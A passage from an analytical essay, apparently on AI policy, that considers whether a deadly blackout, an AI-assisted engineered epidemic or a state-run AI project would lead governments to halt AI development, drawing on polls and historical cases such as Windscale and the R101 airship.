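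The second rule seems much more likely, because companies could meet it and officials could check it. The blackout would therefore probably halt development at the responsible company for some months, after which testing would become compulsory for all developers. A second deadly accident soon after the restart would raise the chance of a lasting halt more than a higher death toll in the first would.

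### An epidemic begun by people who used AI

Suppose a small group makes a virus with the help of AI models and releases it, and the epidemic kills two million people worldwide in a year. This would be 5,000 times as deadly as the blackout, but it would probably do less to stop AI development.

If a group made a virus using AI, investigators would have to show that people had made it and that AI had helped. The first could be difficult, since governments still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Even if the police caught the group, defenders of AI would argue that it could have made the virus from textbooks, given enough time. The group might have spread its questions across several accounts and companies, or run a model on its own computers that left no record for investigators. A company that found the conversations in its files would have good reason to seek legal advice before disclosing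 them.

The public would also have people to blame. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. After an epidemic like this, most people would want the group punished, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA checked more closely, and safeguards in AI models strengthened. Such safeguards have already been proposed, and in June 66 per cent of voters preferred mandatory standards that included measures against bioweapons to a ban.

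Governments would also want AI for the response. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas of life in the Annenberg surveys where more Americans expected AI to help than to harm, by 57 to 16 per cent. During an epidemic, a company could offer its best model to vaccine researchers, and a minister who wanted to halt development would have to explain why that help should stop improving. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that people would respond to a disaster with more AI fits the epidemic much better than the blackout.

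The epidemic would come closer to meeting one of the Option Space's conditions, because it would harm every country, including China. That would give Washington and Beijing a shared reason to act. They also had one during COVID-19, but spent much of the pandemic accusing each other of starting it. If the group had used an AI model from one of the two countries, officials in the other would blame that country. Governments would also be busy with hospitals for the first year, much as the White House was busy with terrorism and Iraq when Columbia was lost.

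A larger disaster might end one kind of AI, the downloadable model, at least in some countries. Developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so governments might forbid companies to release the most capable new ones for download. Companies that sell access to models on their own computers would have little reason to object, since the ban would remove free competitors. Developers who publish their models would fight the ban, and copies of older models would remain on thousands of computers.

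The epidemic could have a larger effect if the records showed that one company's model had guided the group through every step, despite warnings from the company's staff. The public would then blame the company as well as the killers, and the company, like LILCO, would need favours from officials whose voters despised it. Even then, the public would direct its anger first at that company.

### Whether a state-run project would be easier to stop

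Both examples assume that private companies are building AI. A government could instead run the work itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme for advanced AI.

A government can legally stop its own project with one order, as Britain did with its airships, and has no private owner to compensate. Germany had licensed private nuclear plants, and closing them led to almost ten years in court and €2.43 billion in payments to the owners. An American law that ended work at Anthropic and OpenAI would bring lawsuits from companies whose investors value them at more than $1 trillion each. A single state project would also end the race among American companies, each of which is now reluctant to stop while the others continue.

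But the public would be less likely to learn that something had gone wrong. People heard about the July breach because two companies disclosed it, and about the dangers inside the laboratories because Coxon and others could resign and speak. Staff on a classified project could go to prison for speaking out. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments had detected it. A government that ran the project would also judge the project's safety itself, as the Air Ministry did with R101, when nobody was strong enough to refuse the minister.

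Britain's Windscale fire shows how a military state project can survive an accident. In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons caught fire on the coast of north-west England and spread radioactive material over the surrounding farms. The government permanently closed that reactor and its twin, quickly, at little cost and without a court case. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full inquiry report secret, and the public did not see it until 1988. Britain went on making bombs with plutonium from newer reactors at Calder Hall next door.

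A project's purpose probably matters more than who owns it. British ministers could do without airships meant for passengers and mail, but the US Navy wanted its airships for scouting and kept flying them after the Akron crash. The United States would take over AI development mainly to stay ahead of China. An accident would not remove that reason, and officials could present a halt as surrender. A state-run project would therefore probably be harder to stop than private ones, even though stopping it would be legally simpler.

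A government is more likely to end a state-backed project when the threat that motivated it fades than after an accident. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and the war in Angola, where its troops had fought, had wound down. No accident prompted the decision. For an American AI project, the equivalent would be good evidence that China had stopped its own.
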